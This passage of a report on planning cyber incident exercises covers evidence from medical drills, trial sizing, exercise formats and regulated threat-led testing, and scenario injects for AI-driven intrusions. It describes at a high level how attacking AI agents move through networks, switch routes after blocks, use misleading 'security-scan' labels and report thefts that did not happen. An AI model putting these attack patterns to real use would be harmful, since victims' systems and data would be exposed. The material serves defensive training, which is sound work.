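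Researchers have studied exercises for epidemics, chemical accidents and similar health emergencies in more depth. Skryabina and colleagues surveyed the existing research in a 2017 scoping review. In their own review, Chambers and colleagues cite it among the evidence that exercises increase participants' knowledge, competence and confidence and help organisations find gaps in their plans. They describe research on performance in real emergencies as underdeveloped, with only a few studies, mainly of healthcare settings and first responders.

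Their own review, which looked for ways to design better exercises, shows why the literature is hard to build on. Ten of the 15 studies describe a single exercise, and only six report enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. In many of the 15, the people who designed the exercise also drew the lessons from it.

The finding about gaps in plans applies well to cyber incidents. An out-of-date phone number is a problem in an intrusion as much as in an epidemic, and an organisation doesn't need trial evidence to justify correcting it. Gains in knowledge carry over less reliably, because the right response to an intruder depends on what the intruder does next.

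The best evidence on outcomes for real people comes from maternity care. In *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (2008), Draycott and colleagues studied Southmead Hospital in Bristol. Shoulder dystocia is an emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head is born, and staff have minutes to free it. The hospital made all its maternity staff practise on a mannequin every year. In the four years before the training, 30 of 324 babies with shoulder dystocia were injured at birth (9.3 percent). In a four-year period afterwards, 6 of 262 were injured (2.3 percent).

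Staff behaviour also changed, which makes the result more believable. Staff used the recommended first manoeuvre in 29 percent of cases before the training and 87 percent afterwards. The main weakness is that this was a before-and-after comparison in one hospital. Other things may have improved in the same years, and the hospital employed the people who designed the course.

*Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand et al., 2020) reports on THISTLE, a later trial that tested whether the benefit would spread to 12 Scottish maternity units using a broader package of obstetric drills from the Bristol group. Units started the training in a random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison. The researchers measured newborns' condition rather than birth injuries, counting full-term babies with a low Apgar score (a quick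 rating of that condition) five minutes after birth.

Across 87,204 births, the planned analysis found 21 percent lower odds of a low score after training, but the uncertainty ranged from a 37 percent reduction to a 1 percent increase. When the researchers used the dates on which units actually began training, the effect disappeared (odds ratio 1.01). Two units never introduced the training, others started early or late, and the content varied widely between units.

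An intrusion is harder to train for than a difficult birth. Southmead's staff saw about 70 cases of shoulder dystocia a year, the correct manoeuvres stayed the same, and nobody was working against them. A company's response team may go years between serious incidents, and the next attacker may get in a different way. Southmead's results are therefore closer to the best an incident exercise could achieve than to what a planner should expect.

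The Scottish result applies more directly because it concerns how organisations adopt training developed elsewhere. A pump manufacturer that buys a ready-made scenario gets the slides but not the people who made them effective. It would have to add its own phone numbers, systems and staffing before it could expect much from the exercise.

### No outcome data yet on AI-driven intrusions

No study appears to have measured whether exercises reduce the harm from real AI-driven intrusions. There has been little time to do so, because attackers only began using ARTEX in August 2026. Anwar and Liu put AI agents on the trainee's own team and did not test how people respond to an AI attacker.

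IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) covers a much wider category than AI-driven intrusions. It reports a 56 percent rise in "AI-driven attacks", led by deepfake impersonations and AI-enabled malware. The 602 organisations surveyed were breached between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), so all the breaches came before the summer's wave.

The older figures describe slower incidents. In IBM's 2025 report, organisations took an average of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. Shortening an approval from two hours to one makes almost no difference over 241 days, but it can decide the outcome of a three-hour attack. Exercises that speed up decisions could therefore be more useful now than past data suggest. They could also be less useful, if attackers move too fast for people to respond in time and only automatic containment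 helps. Planners can't tell from the existing studies which is closer to the truth.

### Why a direct trial is so hard

Serious breaches are rare, which makes it hard to test whether exercises prevent them by randomly assigning organisations to hold exercises or not and counting the breaches in each group. Suppose that 5 percent of organisations have a serious breach in a given year, and that exercises would lower this to 4 percent. That would be a worthwhile reduction of a fifth.

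A trial needs enough organisations to tell such a difference from chance. The usual standard is an 80 percent probability of detecting a real effect (the trial's power), with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in either direction if there is no effect. For two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

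The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the false-alarm limit and the power. With rates of 5 and 4 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,700 organisations per group and 13,400 in total. The number grows quickly with a smaller effect or a lower starting rate, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Real rates may be lower than 5 percent. The insurer Coalition had a claims rate of 1.54 percent in 2025 among more than 100,000 policyholders (Risk & Insurance, *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*, 2026). The table applies the formula to that rate and to the 13 percent reduction from Marsh McLennan. The five-year row counts organisations with at least one serious breach and assumes the same risk each year.

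| Yearly rate without exercises | Yearly rate with exercises | Length of trial | Organisations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1 year | about 6,700 |
| 5% | 4% | 5 years | about 1,500 |
| 5% | 4.35% (13% lower) | 1 year | about 16,600 |
| 1.54% | 1.34% (13% lower) | 1 year | about 55,600 |

The study in the last row would need about 111,000 organisations, roughly Coalition's whole customer base. Five years of follow-up would reduce the first number to one an insurer could manage, but the control group would have to go without exercises throughout, so organisations required to run them yearly couldn't join. Attacks would also change over that period, so the result might describe a threat that no longer existed.

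Even a trial of the right size could give a misleading answer. If exercises make a team better at noticing intruders, the exercised group will discover and report more breaches, and may look worse as a result. Shared suppliers also mean that a trial would need to be larger than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that incidents are independent, but a compromise like the one at ConnectWise can expose thousands of customers on the same day, and a thousand linked incidents provide much less information than a thousand separate ones.

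Public health has the same problem. Savoia and colleagues' *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2014) notes that large emergencies are too rare for researchers to test statistically which preparations lead to a good response.

### Outcomes that a trial could measure

Because breaches are scarce, researchers could instead measure something that every organisation can produce on demand. The time from an alert to an authorised containment decision is a good candidate because the time budget depends on it directly. Suppose this time has a standard deviation of 90 minutes across organisations, and a trial should detect an improvement of 45 minutes, the amount by which the night team was late. At the same power and false-alarm limit, the trial would need about 63 organisations per group. The 90 minutes is a guess. If the true figure were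 180, the trial would need about 250 per group, still far fewer than 6,700.

An insurer or an industry association could run such a trial within a year. It would recruit 130 organisations, pick half at random to hold an exercise immediately, and promise the other half the same exercise in seven months. After six months, every organisation would receive an unannounced test alert at night, which one or two of its managers would have agreed to beforehand. The people timing the responses would not know which group each organisation was in. The test would need a different scenario from the exercise, or it would only measure how well people remember the answers.

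On the same night, assessors could also send five alerts together and record whether the analyst picks out the serious one first, check whether the deputy answers when the system owner doesn't, and ask a technician to restore one server from backup. A ransomware study that Woods and Seymour review gives the restoration test some support. Having backups made no statistical difference to whether victims paid the ransom, but 65 percent of organisations that could recover paid, compared with 84 percent of those that couldn't. Woods and Seymour rightly call this somewhat tautological, but it is a good argument for timing a real restoration instead of asking whether backups exist.

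Nobody has yet shown that organisations that decide faster in a test lose less in a real attack. The link is plausible when an attack takes three hours, but weaker when the intruder has been inside for months. An insurer could check it by tracking the tested organisations' claims for some years and comparing fast with slow responders, though this would show only a correlation. A negative result could come much sooner. If organisations that had exercised six months earlier took just as long to reach a decision at night, there would be little reason to expect that kind of exercise to help against a three-hour attack.

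## Choosing between a tabletop, a functional exercise and a live attack test

Phoning an executive at three in the morning costs almost nothing and tests the step that delayed the night team. A covert attack on production systems can cost hundreds of thousands of euros without testing that step, because the few insiders who know about the attack may intervene before anyone has to switch off a real service. The two exercises test different things, so an organisation can easily pay for the wrong one if it hasn't decided what it wants to find out.

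### What a discussion can settle

A tabletop exercise doesn't show whether the pump manufacturer could act within three hours, because people only say what they would do, and the scenario pauses while they talk. The IT manager might take five seconds to say, "I'd ring the duty executive and we'd take the sales server offline," but in the night-time example, getting approval and isolating the system took 140 minutes. The opposite also happens, when a group debates the shutdown for half an hour while the fictional intruder waits.

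Participants can also be wrong about their own abilities. A technician may believe that restoring the server takes an hour, and no one will object if no one in the room has ever tried it.

Many decisions in an incident have little to do with speed, such as whether the analyst on duty may disconnect the sales server without asking, or who can authorise paying for outside responders. If the system owner and the finance director give different answers in a tabletop, they are unlikely to agree during a real incident. A bad result in a tabletop is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a good result shows little more than that the participants know the plan.

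Discussion also suits legal duties and public statements, because their deadlines are longer. Under EU data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator. Its lawyer can spend twenty minutes finding the right form without causing a failure, but might cause one by not knowing about the duty.

Tabletops also teach managers what an attack looks like. In The Register's *From AI to analog, cybersecurity tabletop exercises look a little different* (2025), Mark Lance of the security company GuidePoint says that senior leaders typically leave a ransomware session knowing more about the threat. GuidePoint has a commercial interest in the subject, but the claim is modest. An executive who has attended such a session should also need less explanation if an attack happens at night.

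A timed tabletop restores some of the missing pressure. The facilitator keeps the scenario moving while people talk, and makes each action take as long as the organisation's own tickets and call records show it takes. For the night attack, the meeting could start at minute 85, when the incident lead hears of the alert, and run in real time. The group then has 75 minutes to get approval from an executive who is not in the room, which fits into a two-hour meeting. However, the participants are awake and expecting bad news, so their time is a best case.

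### Drills, functional exercises and ranges

An unannounced call-out drill tests whether the people named in the plan answer the phone. The organiser rings the system owner at night, says immediately that this is a drill, and records how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to decide. The drill can expose wrong numbers and silenced phones, but it provides little evidence of whether that person would decide well.

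One successful call proves very little. If the calls are independent, then at the usual 95 percent confidence level, five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 percent. Twenty out of twenty lower that limit to 14 percent. An organisation has the resources for twenty phone calls, spread over a year and several people, but not for twenty functional exercises.

A functional exercise shows how long staff take to get from an alert to a decision, and where the process stalls. The organisers can put five alerts in the queue and see which one the analyst opens first. But because they wrote the alerts themselves, they can't tell whether the company's monitoring would have raised them. They usually simulate containment as well, so a technician may "isolate" a server without discovering that the isolation tool no longer works on it.

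Buyers should check how a supplier defines each type of exercise. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC launches cyber incident exercising scheme*, the NCSC approves suppliers for "table-top" and "live-play" exercises. A live-play exercise may be closer to a functional exercise than to a real attack. The NCSC also offers Exercise in a Box, a tool whose generic scenarios are good enough for finding out who may authorise a shutdown.

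Incident handlers can practise on a cyber range against an attacker who reacts to them. A range is the best place to learn the technical work of finding and removing an intruder. But it contains only what somebody thought to copy, so it won't include a dealer portal that the IT manager has forgotten. It also won't include the executive who has to approve a shutdown.

In joint red-and-blue testing, often called purple teaming, the attackers carry out one technique at a time while the defenders watch for it. If the attackers create a new administrator account and no alert appears, both sides can adjust the monitoring and try again within the hour. This finds blind spots quickly, but it can't measure the defenders' alertness because they know what is coming.

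In threat-led testing, hired testers secretly attack production systems, using research on who is likely to target the organisation and how. It is the only format here in which the defenders face a skilled opponent on their own network without warning, and it carries the highest risk.

The lengths and staffing below are rough planning figures, apart from the 12 weeks, which is a minimum in EU rules for financial firms.

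| Format | Typical length | Staff besides the participants | Risk to operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 1 to 4 hours | A facilitator and a data collector | Practically none |
| Unannounced call-out drill | 15 to 60 minutes | One caller, and a manager who has agreed to it | Very low, though someone may act before hearing that it is a drill |
| Functional exercise | Half a day to 2 days, after weeks of preparation | About 3 to 10 controllers, simulators and data collectors | Low, though staff may overlook a real alert |
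| Range exercise | 1 to 5 days | Range technicians and a red team | Very low, but the defenders are away from their posts |
| Joint red-and-blue testing | Half a day to a week | 2 to 4 testers | Low to moderate on production systems |
| Threat-led test | At least 12 weeks of attack, in a project of most of a year | A control team, an intelligence provider, testers and the authority's test managers | Highest, including crashes and loss of data |

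### How a threat-led test works

The main European model is the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which sets out how authorities, financial firms and hired specialists run a test together. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) made much the same method binding under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on how financial firms withstand computer failures and cyberattacks.

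A bank that is due for a test first appoints a control team, a handful of people senior enough to reach the board, who are the only ones in the bank to know about the test. The authority assigns test managers, preferably at least two, and the European Commission strongly encourages the authority not to let them supervise the same bank during the test. The participants use a codename, because the bank's defenders, known as the blue team, would be more watchful than usual if they knew a test was coming.

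The control team then sets the scope by choosing critical functions, such as outgoing payments. It can also consider a function's symbolic or political importance. An outside intelligence provider spends about four weeks studying the bank's exposed systems and the groups likely to attack them, and proposes scenarios. The testers use these scenarios to write a plan with "flags", which are agreed targets, such as a harmless file on the payments server, that show how far the testers got.

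The covert attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers study the bank from outside, break in, and move through live systems towards the flags. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network, as long as the authority agrees. This avoids wasting the remaining weeks, but anyone reading the results should check which flags the testers reached only with help, because they did not defeat the defences that the leg-up let them bypass.

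The control team has to follow what the blue team is doing. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) makes the control team responsible for managing any escalation the test causes. Otherwise the bank might call the police about its own testers or stop everyone's payments. This safeguard limits what the test can show about senior managers, who may never have to make the most difficult decision.

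If the defenders catch the testers early, the testers can still resume the attack, an approach called "catch-and-release". This open cooperation between the two sides is a last resort during the covert phase. The ECB (2025) allows it only after the control team's leader has suspended the test and a test manager has approved.

Once the control team, the intelligence provider, the testers and the test managers agree to end the attack, the blue team learns that it was a test. Both sides write reports, then replay the attack together and compare what the testers did with what the blue team saw. They also hold a purple-teaming exercise, for which the ECB allows ten weeks, and can use it to try alternative attacks or finish steps that the testers ran out of time for. The bank then draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses. The test has no pass or fail, which makes it easier for the bank to be honest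 about what went wrong.

In a live attack test, the intelligence work, attack and closing exercises can take 26 weeks (4 + 12 + 10), not counting preparation and repairs. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190* estimates that a typical test takes 9 to 14 months and costs €150,000 to €500,000. This is one company's estimate, and the company doesn't have to take such tests itself.

Attacking live systems can crash them or expose customers' data, so testers and clients agree on limits in advance. LRQA, which sells such tests, describes strict controls on when its testers may move to a more sensitive tier of systems.

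### Who has to take one, and how often

DORA requires the firms that authorities select to take a threat-led test at least every three years. The law has applied since January 2025, so the first cycle ends in January 2028. The main candidates are banks, payment and electronic money institutions, insurers, trading venues, and the central institutions that clear and settle trades. Authorities can excuse a firm that is large enough to qualify if its risks and its importance to the financial system don't justify a test, and they can add other types of firm. The ECB is the authority in charge for the largest banks under its supervision, as Regulation Tomorrow explains. Some firms may use their own staff as testers, but they must use outside testers for at least every third test, and the intelligence provider is always external.

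TIBER-EU can also cover firms outside DORA, including those in other industries such as telecommunications, if a national authority wishes. These firms are also normally tested every three years, because of the cost.

The ECB modelled TIBER-EU on CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme, which follows a similar sequence of scoping, intelligence, covert attack and review. British financial regulators ask particular banks, insurers and other important firms to take part, and they set the timing themselves rather than follow an interval fixed by law. NCC Group, a testing company, links CBEST and similar schemes to a move towards attacking live, business-critical systems.

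The NCSC's Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme (CyAS), announced on 11 November 2026, extends this kind of testing well beyond finance. *NCSC launches new CyAS scheme to bolster UK cyber resilience* (Chapman, 2026) describes it as designed mainly for government and critical infrastructure. The NCSC assesses commercial testers against its own standard, and organisations choose from the approved list. A standard is useful because the quality of these services can vary significantly, as the NCSC's *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)* notes. The scheme is voluntary for now and sets no fixed interval between tests, but regulators helped develop it and may come to expect organisations to use it.

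According to Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience*, CyAS testers study the client's own systems and exposure, and needn't limit themselves to documented attack methods. They don't depend on purchased intelligence about particular groups. This approach probably suits AI-driven intrusions better, because an agent that tries every way in will use whichever weakness it finds, even if that doesn't match the reported habits of the group behind it. Intelligence-led testing makes more sense for a bank that expects a patient attacker with a particular goal.

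A client can order a full simulation that starts from outside, or an "assumed breach" that starts inside the network. An assumed breach skips the break-in, so more of the budget goes on detection and response. SC Media UK's *NCSC launches guidance for cyber adversary simulation scheme* reports that organisations should already have sound risk assessments and strong detection before they take part. A company with no one watching its alerts would learn only about that gap, which it could have found without paying for a simulation.

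The safeguards resemble those in finance. A scoping meeting identifies business impacts that the testers must avoid, and the testers clean up after the test (Shepherd, 2026, *NCSC puts critical infrastructure to the test with new assessment scheme*). The client can pause or stop the test at any time, and the provider must register it with the NCSC beforehand, according to SC Media UK's *National Cyber Security Centre launches adversary simulation scheme*. The NCSC is running an early version of the scheme to gauge demand and refine the method, so these details may change.

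### Can automated testing keep up?

Penetration tests are limited because they are periodic and run at human speed, so the FBI proposes automated testing inside the network to find routes to administrator rights before an automated attacker does. Threat-led tests share at least some of these limits, but how often a test is run and how fast its simulated attacker moves are separate problems.

A three-year interval between tests is too long for finding ordinary weaknesses. If a faulty setting appears at a random point in the cycle, the next test comes 18 months later on average. Software that tests every night would cut the average delay to 12 hours for faults it can detect, and it should be able to detect many of the familiar weaknesses that AI agents now exploit.

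The slow pace of threat-led tests is easier to change. Testers who have 12 weeks and want to stay unnoticed behave like the quiet attacker among the three profiles, and barely like the fast, noisy one. But the 12 weeks are a minimum for the whole attack phase, and the EU rules let testers run scenarios one after another or at the same time. A bank could therefore ask for a loud three-hour attack in the final week, when there is little secrecy left to protect. Testers would need suitable tools. *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities*, research for the UK's technology department (DSIT), described red teams as relying on specialists' manual work until automation matured. Given models' later results on the AI Security Institute's hardest range, that limit may not last long. Using AI agents on live systems also creates safety problems.

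Continuous automated testing repeats attack steps on a schedule or whenever the network changes. The software might start from an ordinary employee's account, look for a chain of small misconfigurations that leads to an administrator's account, and report the chain to the security team. It can then run the same steps again after the repair. Muncaster quotes Andrew Costis of AttackIQ, which sells this kind of testing, as saying that teams must do this to check that a fix has worked. Costis has a commercial interest, but a test held every three years clearly can't provide that check.

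The software would leave most of what went wrong for the night team untested, because nobody has to wake an executive or work out whether the warehouse can manage without its order system. It also produces findings faster than many organisations can deal with them. A team that can close five attack routes a month gains little from a list of fifty, unless it knows which five lead to the payroll database.

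Constant testing could make analysts worse at spotting real attacks. An analyst who sees a genuine test every night has good reason to believe an attacker's "security-scan" label. Staff need to be able to verify each test against something outside the traffic, such as a schedule that an intruder can't read or alter.

The automated tests can also start an exercise for people. For example, once a quarter the organiser could leave one test off the schedule and let its alerts reach the SOC as if they were real. A controller would time the analyst's response and step in before anyone disconnected a production system. Unlike an ordinary functional exercise, this would also test whether the monitoring raised an alert.

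### Putting technicians and executives in the same exercise

Technical tests and executive tabletops usually happen separately, so executives rehearse a fictional attack while the real findings go into a report they may never read. IBM sells an exercise that combines the two. Its testers study the client, use AI to prepare tailored deceptive messages, and try to break in. Their findings become the scenario for a crisis exercise with both technical staff and business leaders. IBM says this shows how a technical attack grows into a business crisis, and that AI has cut some of the preparation from days to an hour.

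These are a vendor's claims, and IBM gives no results from clients. The idea is still sensible, because executives can dismiss a generic scenario as unrealistic more easily than an attack route that testers found in the company's own network last month.

An organisation can get much of this without buying a new product. It can take one attack route from its latest penetration test or automated scan, remove the technical detail, and use it in a timed tabletop. The analyst who would receive the alert in a real attack should attend and explain it to the executive in a few sentences. If the executive needs half an hour of questions before deciding, the exercise has revealed an approval delay that neither a scan nor a separate executive meeting would have shown.

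### Matching the question to the format

The table lists the cheapest adequate format for each question. A firm that DORA requires to run a threat-led test can't substitute a cheaper format.

| Question | Cheapest adequate format | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may shut down a critical service, and who is the deputy? | One-hour tabletop | Whether either of them answers at night |
| Whom must we notify, and what would we tell the public? | Tabletop with the lawyer and communications staff | Whether the facts would be available in time |
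| Can we reach someone with authority at 3 a.m.? | Call-out drill, repeated on different nights | Whether that person would decide well |
| Could our managers agree on containment within 75 minutes? | Timed tabletop in real time | How much longer it takes with tired people in different places |
| Does the analyst pick out the serious alert among five? | Functional exercise | Whether our monitoring would raise that alert |
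| Can our handlers remove an intruder who adapts? | Range exercise | Whether they could do it on our own network |
| Does our monitoring notice a particular technique? | Joint red-and-blue testing | Whether anyone would react without warning |
| Has a new route to administrator rights opened since last month? | Continuous automated testing | Everything people would have to decide |
| Would we notice a skilled intruder already inside our network? | Covert assumed-breach test | Whether the intruder could have got in |
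| Could a skilled attacker get from outside to our most critical systems? | Full threat-led test or CyAS simulation | How senior managers would handle a real shutdown |

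## Writing a scenario that shows what an AI attacker changes

Replacing "a criminal group" with "an AI agent" in last year's ransomware script is the quickest way to write an AI scenario, but participants then make the same decisions as the year before. The file server still locks up at ten o'clock, the extortion note still arrives at half past, and the lawyer and the finance director still discuss whether to pay. Everyone leaves wrongly thinking that they have practised for an AI-driven intrusion.

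Organisers of large cyber exercises had a similar problem when they added disinformation to their scripts. Sokk (2025), a master's thesis based on a literature review and expert interviews, found that the new theme had only a modest effect, mainly because organisers tied it weakly to the exercise's objectives and scoring. An AI theme will probably do no better if nobody records a decision that depends on it.

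### A test for every inject

Before keeping an inject, the planner can ask whether the right response would differ if the attacker were a team of people. The locked file server fails this test, because staff would isolate it and restore the backups either way. An inject passes if the analyst disables a stolen account and a different account logs in to the same server two minutes later. People might need hours to find another way in, so the defenders could reasonably finish investigating before acting again. Against AI agents, they should look for every account the intruder could have reached and revoke them all together.

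The fair comparison for an AI attacker is the intruder that the current response plan assumes, usually a few people who need sleep, because a large, skilled human team could do almost anything an AI agent does. Often the only difference is the deadline for a decision or the person who has to make it, and that is enough for the scenario to show what an AI attacker changes.

An inject may be worth using even if it doesn't show what an AI attacker changes. ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, recommends building the exercise around the organisation's own systems, roles and escalation paths, and adding surprises such as a missing stakeholder. An absent executive is a good surprise with any attacker, but staff learn about AI-driven intrusions from it only if the attack continues while they look for a deputy.

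Before writing an inject, the planner should write down the failure it is meant to expose. Vykopal and colleagues found that designers who relied on intuition tended to cover topics that interested them instead of gaps that trainees had. AI is an unusually tempting topic. The researchers suggest starting from existing incident reports and conversations with the people involved, and keeping only activities that serve the exercise's objectives.

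They also found that designers struggle most when they have to switch from thinking of a scenario as a story to thinking of it as a set of conditions. Their exercise software tracks "milestones", statements that are either true or false, such as "the team has disabled the account". The designer has to decide what each milestone triggers, and what happens if the expected action never comes. These decisions matter even more in an AI scenario, because the simulated attacker is supposed to react.

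Participants should not be told that the attacker is an AI. In a real incident they would see only logins and failed requests, and would have to work out from the timing that software is probably making the decisions. The facilitator must give them accurate facts, but characters in the scenario, such as a supplier, can be mistaken about what happened. Synergetic Solutions' *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026), a published tabletop scenario about unidentified AI agents on a web agency's client sites, follows this rule well. Some reports in the story turn out to be wrong, but the narrator never misleads the players.

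### Eight designs and the failures they expose

As in a timed tabletop exercise, the attack continues while people talk or wait for a call back, so the planner sets the time of each step beforehand. Laboratory attacks have been much faster than the three hours of the recorded incidents. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory of industrial equipment. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, and got from a compromised perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Approval by telephone is unlikely to come within 16 minutes, so an exercise at that speed would mostly test automatic controls. A firm with a factory might still run one once to show executives why those controls exist.

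*CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the UK National Cyber Security Centre's description of recent incidents in which automated tools attacked organisations' internet-facing services in quick succession. Some services went down and attackers got into others. This combination makes a good scenario because users will complain about an outage but not about an attacker's quiet login.

**A new route after each block.** The agents in Booz Allen's laboratory adapted when something blocked them. The FBI lists four methods that intruders in real ARTEX attacks used to try to reach the domain controllers, and endpoint protection stopped all four. The planner should prepare two or three alternative routes and let the attacker run out of them. If every block only leads to another login, participants will wrongly learn that defending is pointless.

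The scenario can start with a forgotten system, such as a supplier portal. To find one, the planner can ask the IT department for a list of systems that outsiders can reach and choose one whose owner is unclear. If this takes only five minutes, the planner has found a fault before the exercise starts. According to the FBI, intruders have also used credentials stolen from suppliers to enter through trusted connections between two companies' login systems. Their activity then looks like a partner's ordinary work.

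**Service accounts and machine credentials.** In some ARTEX attacks, the intruders added their own credentials to applications the victim already trusted. Resetting every employee's password would leave those credentials in place. Staff may also hesitate to disable a program's account because nobody remembers what depends on it, and an exercise can show how long they hesitate.

A flood of alerts tests how an analyst chooses among them, since 40 alerts at 40 minutes each would take more than 26 hours. The noise is a by-product of the way the AI agents work. Attackers do not seem to make it on purpose to hide something, but it has much the same effect on the analyst as a deliberate distraction would.

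**An extortion note may claim thefts that the attacker's AI invented.** In the espionage case that Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers' AI reported credentials that did not work. For *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a program that plans attacks for exercises. Instead of relying on the language model's own reports of success, they had it write a file on each target machine and then checked separately that the file existed. A criminal in a hurry may skip such a check and send an extortion note based on whatever the model reported. Some of the sample data in the inject should be genuine, because participants could otherwise dismiss the whole note and be right by luck.

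Defenders may not be able to tell whether activity comes from a test, a company's AI agent or an intruder. A hired tester and a criminal who both use ARTEX could produce the same traffic, and a company's own agents may read thousands of records at night. Synergetic Solutions' scenario uses this doubt well. The fictional agency blocks what looks like a competitor's data-collecting program, then finds that an account nobody remembers approving has changed a setting on another client's site.

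The sample injects in the table come from different kinds of organisation, and each would need local names and systems. "Observed" means that investigators have reported the behaviour in real attacks, not that anyone has shown the inject to work.

| Design | Sample inject | Failure it should expose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that does not pause | While a council's managers debate closing the payments site, the facilitator reads out: "14:40. The intruder has logged in to the payments database." | The plan needs a meeting for a decision that one person could make | Observed (FBI) |
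| Several intrusions at once | A university's exam website goes down. In the same minute, an unknown account starts copying research files. | Everyone works on the outage | Observed (Whitehouse) |
| A new route after each block | Two minutes after a law firm disables a stolen account, another account opens the same client folder. | The team announces containment after the first block | Shown in an experiment (Townsend), with several methods also observed in incidents (FBI) |
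| A forgotten supplier portal | A hospital's caterer reports strange orders through a portal that the hospital thought it had closed. | Nobody owns the system or can order it offline | Observed (FBI) |
| Service accounts and machine credentials | A retailer has reset every employee's password. An hour later, the program that updates the tills logs in from an unfamiliar address. | The team secures people's accounts and overlooks those of programs | Observed (FBI) |
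| A flood of alerts | A bank's SOC receives 200 alerts about failed requests. One in the middle reports a successful login by the printing service. | The analyst works through the queue in order of arrival | Noise observed (FBI), its effect on the analyst reasoned only |
| Invented theft claims | An email names 40 patients whose records the sender claims to hold. The clinic has treated 15 of them. | Managers confirm or deny the theft before anyone checks | Reasoned only, from the false results in Anthropic's case |
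| A test, a company agent or an intruder | An account called "helper-02" changes settings in an insurer's claims system. Its log entries read "approved maintenance". | Nobody can find out within ten minutes whose account it is | Reassuring labels observed in incidents, confusion with a company's own agent reasoned only |

### A three-hour scenario for a mid-sized firm

The pump manufacturer has 400 employees and a contracted SOC with one analyst on duty. Dealers place orders through a portal that a supplier built years ago. A service account called "dealer-sync" copies the orders to the sales server, and the warehouse ships goods based on the orders there.

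This functional exercise runs from 14:00 to 17:00 on a weekday. The participants are the analyst, the IT manager (who acts as incident lead), a technician, the sales director (who owns the sales server), the duty executive, the lawyer and the communications manager. They stay at their own desks and use their usual phones and ticketing system. They know the date but not the scenario. One controller plays the attacker, a simulator plays everyone outside the group, and a data collector records times.

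The technician tells the controller what to isolate or revoke, and the controller confirms it 20 minutes later, the time listed for this step in the time budget. Nobody actually switches anything off. Several of these orders can run in parallel.

The simulated attacker gains privileged access at minute 120 instead of minute 180, which leaves an hour to practise what follows. The daytime team in the time budget would be half an hour too late. To act in time, the team has to be faster than its recorded response times, for example because the executive has approved certain shutdowns in advance.

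| Minute | Inject | Expected decision | Observation that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Forty alerts reach the SOC in two minutes. Most report failed requests to the dealer portal. One reports that dealer-sync has logged in to the sales server from a new address. | The analyst opens the login alert first and calls the incident lead. | Nobody has opened the login alert by minute 30. |
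| 20 | The portal traffic carries the label "authorized-security-scan". | The analyst checks the test schedule, which shows no test today. | The analyst closes any alert because of the label. |
| 35 | The portal's supplier replies that its only contact at the firm left two years ago. | The incident lead takes charge of the portal and orders it offline. | Nobody has ordered it offline by minute 50. |
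| 55, or two minutes after the first block if that is earlier | The backup program's account logs in to the sales server from the same address as dealer-sync did. | The team lists every account stored on the portal and the server, and revokes the exposed ones together. | The team revokes only the account in the latest alert. |
| 65 | The phone app for sales staff stops working after a burst of failed logins. | One person takes the app, and the others stay with the sales server. | Nobody works on the sales server for ten minutes. |
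| 75 | The warehouse manager rings to say that 60 pumps can't ship tonight if the sales server goes offline. | The duty executive weighs the delay against the theft and orders the server isolated. | There is no order by minute 100. |
| 120 | If the team has stopped the attack, the analyst sees only failed logins. If it hasn't, a new administrator account appears. | After a successful defence, the team keeps the blocks in place and watches. Otherwise it treats every administrator credential as suspect. | The team reconnects the server at once, or deletes the new account and declares the incident over. |
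| 135 | An email claims the theft of 1.2 million customer records and attaches 20. Eight belong to real dealers. The firm has never heard of the other 12 companies. | The lawyer and the technician compare the sample with the database and the logs. The communications manager says only that the firm is investigating. | Anyone confirms or denies the whole claim, or dismisses it because of the 12 false records. |
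| 150 | An account called "inv-agent" reads 900 invoices in a minute. It belongs to the firm's own invoicing agent. | The team finds the owner in a register and confirms the job by phone. | Nobody knows whose account it is by minute 160. |
| 165 | The controller asks for a handover to the night shift. | The incident lead lists the accounts, machines and data still in doubt. | The list leaves out something the intruder used. |

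The attack ends if, by minute 120, the portal is offline, the sales server is isolated and both stolen accounts are disabled. Each of these takes 20 minutes, so the team must give the last order by minute 100. The controller should set this condition before the exercise and keep to it. If the team finishes early, the controller should allow it a quiet half-hour rather than invent another route for the attacker, which would punish the team for doing well.

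The scenario needs to allow for a team that acts early. If an analyst asks at minute 15 for dealer-sync to be disabled, the block takes effect at minute 35 and the backup account appears at minute 37. If the team isolates the sales server before the warehouse manager rings, the manager rings to complain instead of to warn, and the executive has to decide whether to keep the server offline. The extortion email remains plausible even after an early defence, because the intruder was on the server from minute 10.

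The failures also need different fixes. If nobody takes charge of the portal, the firm's list of systems is wrong, and more practice won't correct it. If the team does everything well until the executive has to choose between the shipment and the server, the firm probably needs a rule for that choice.

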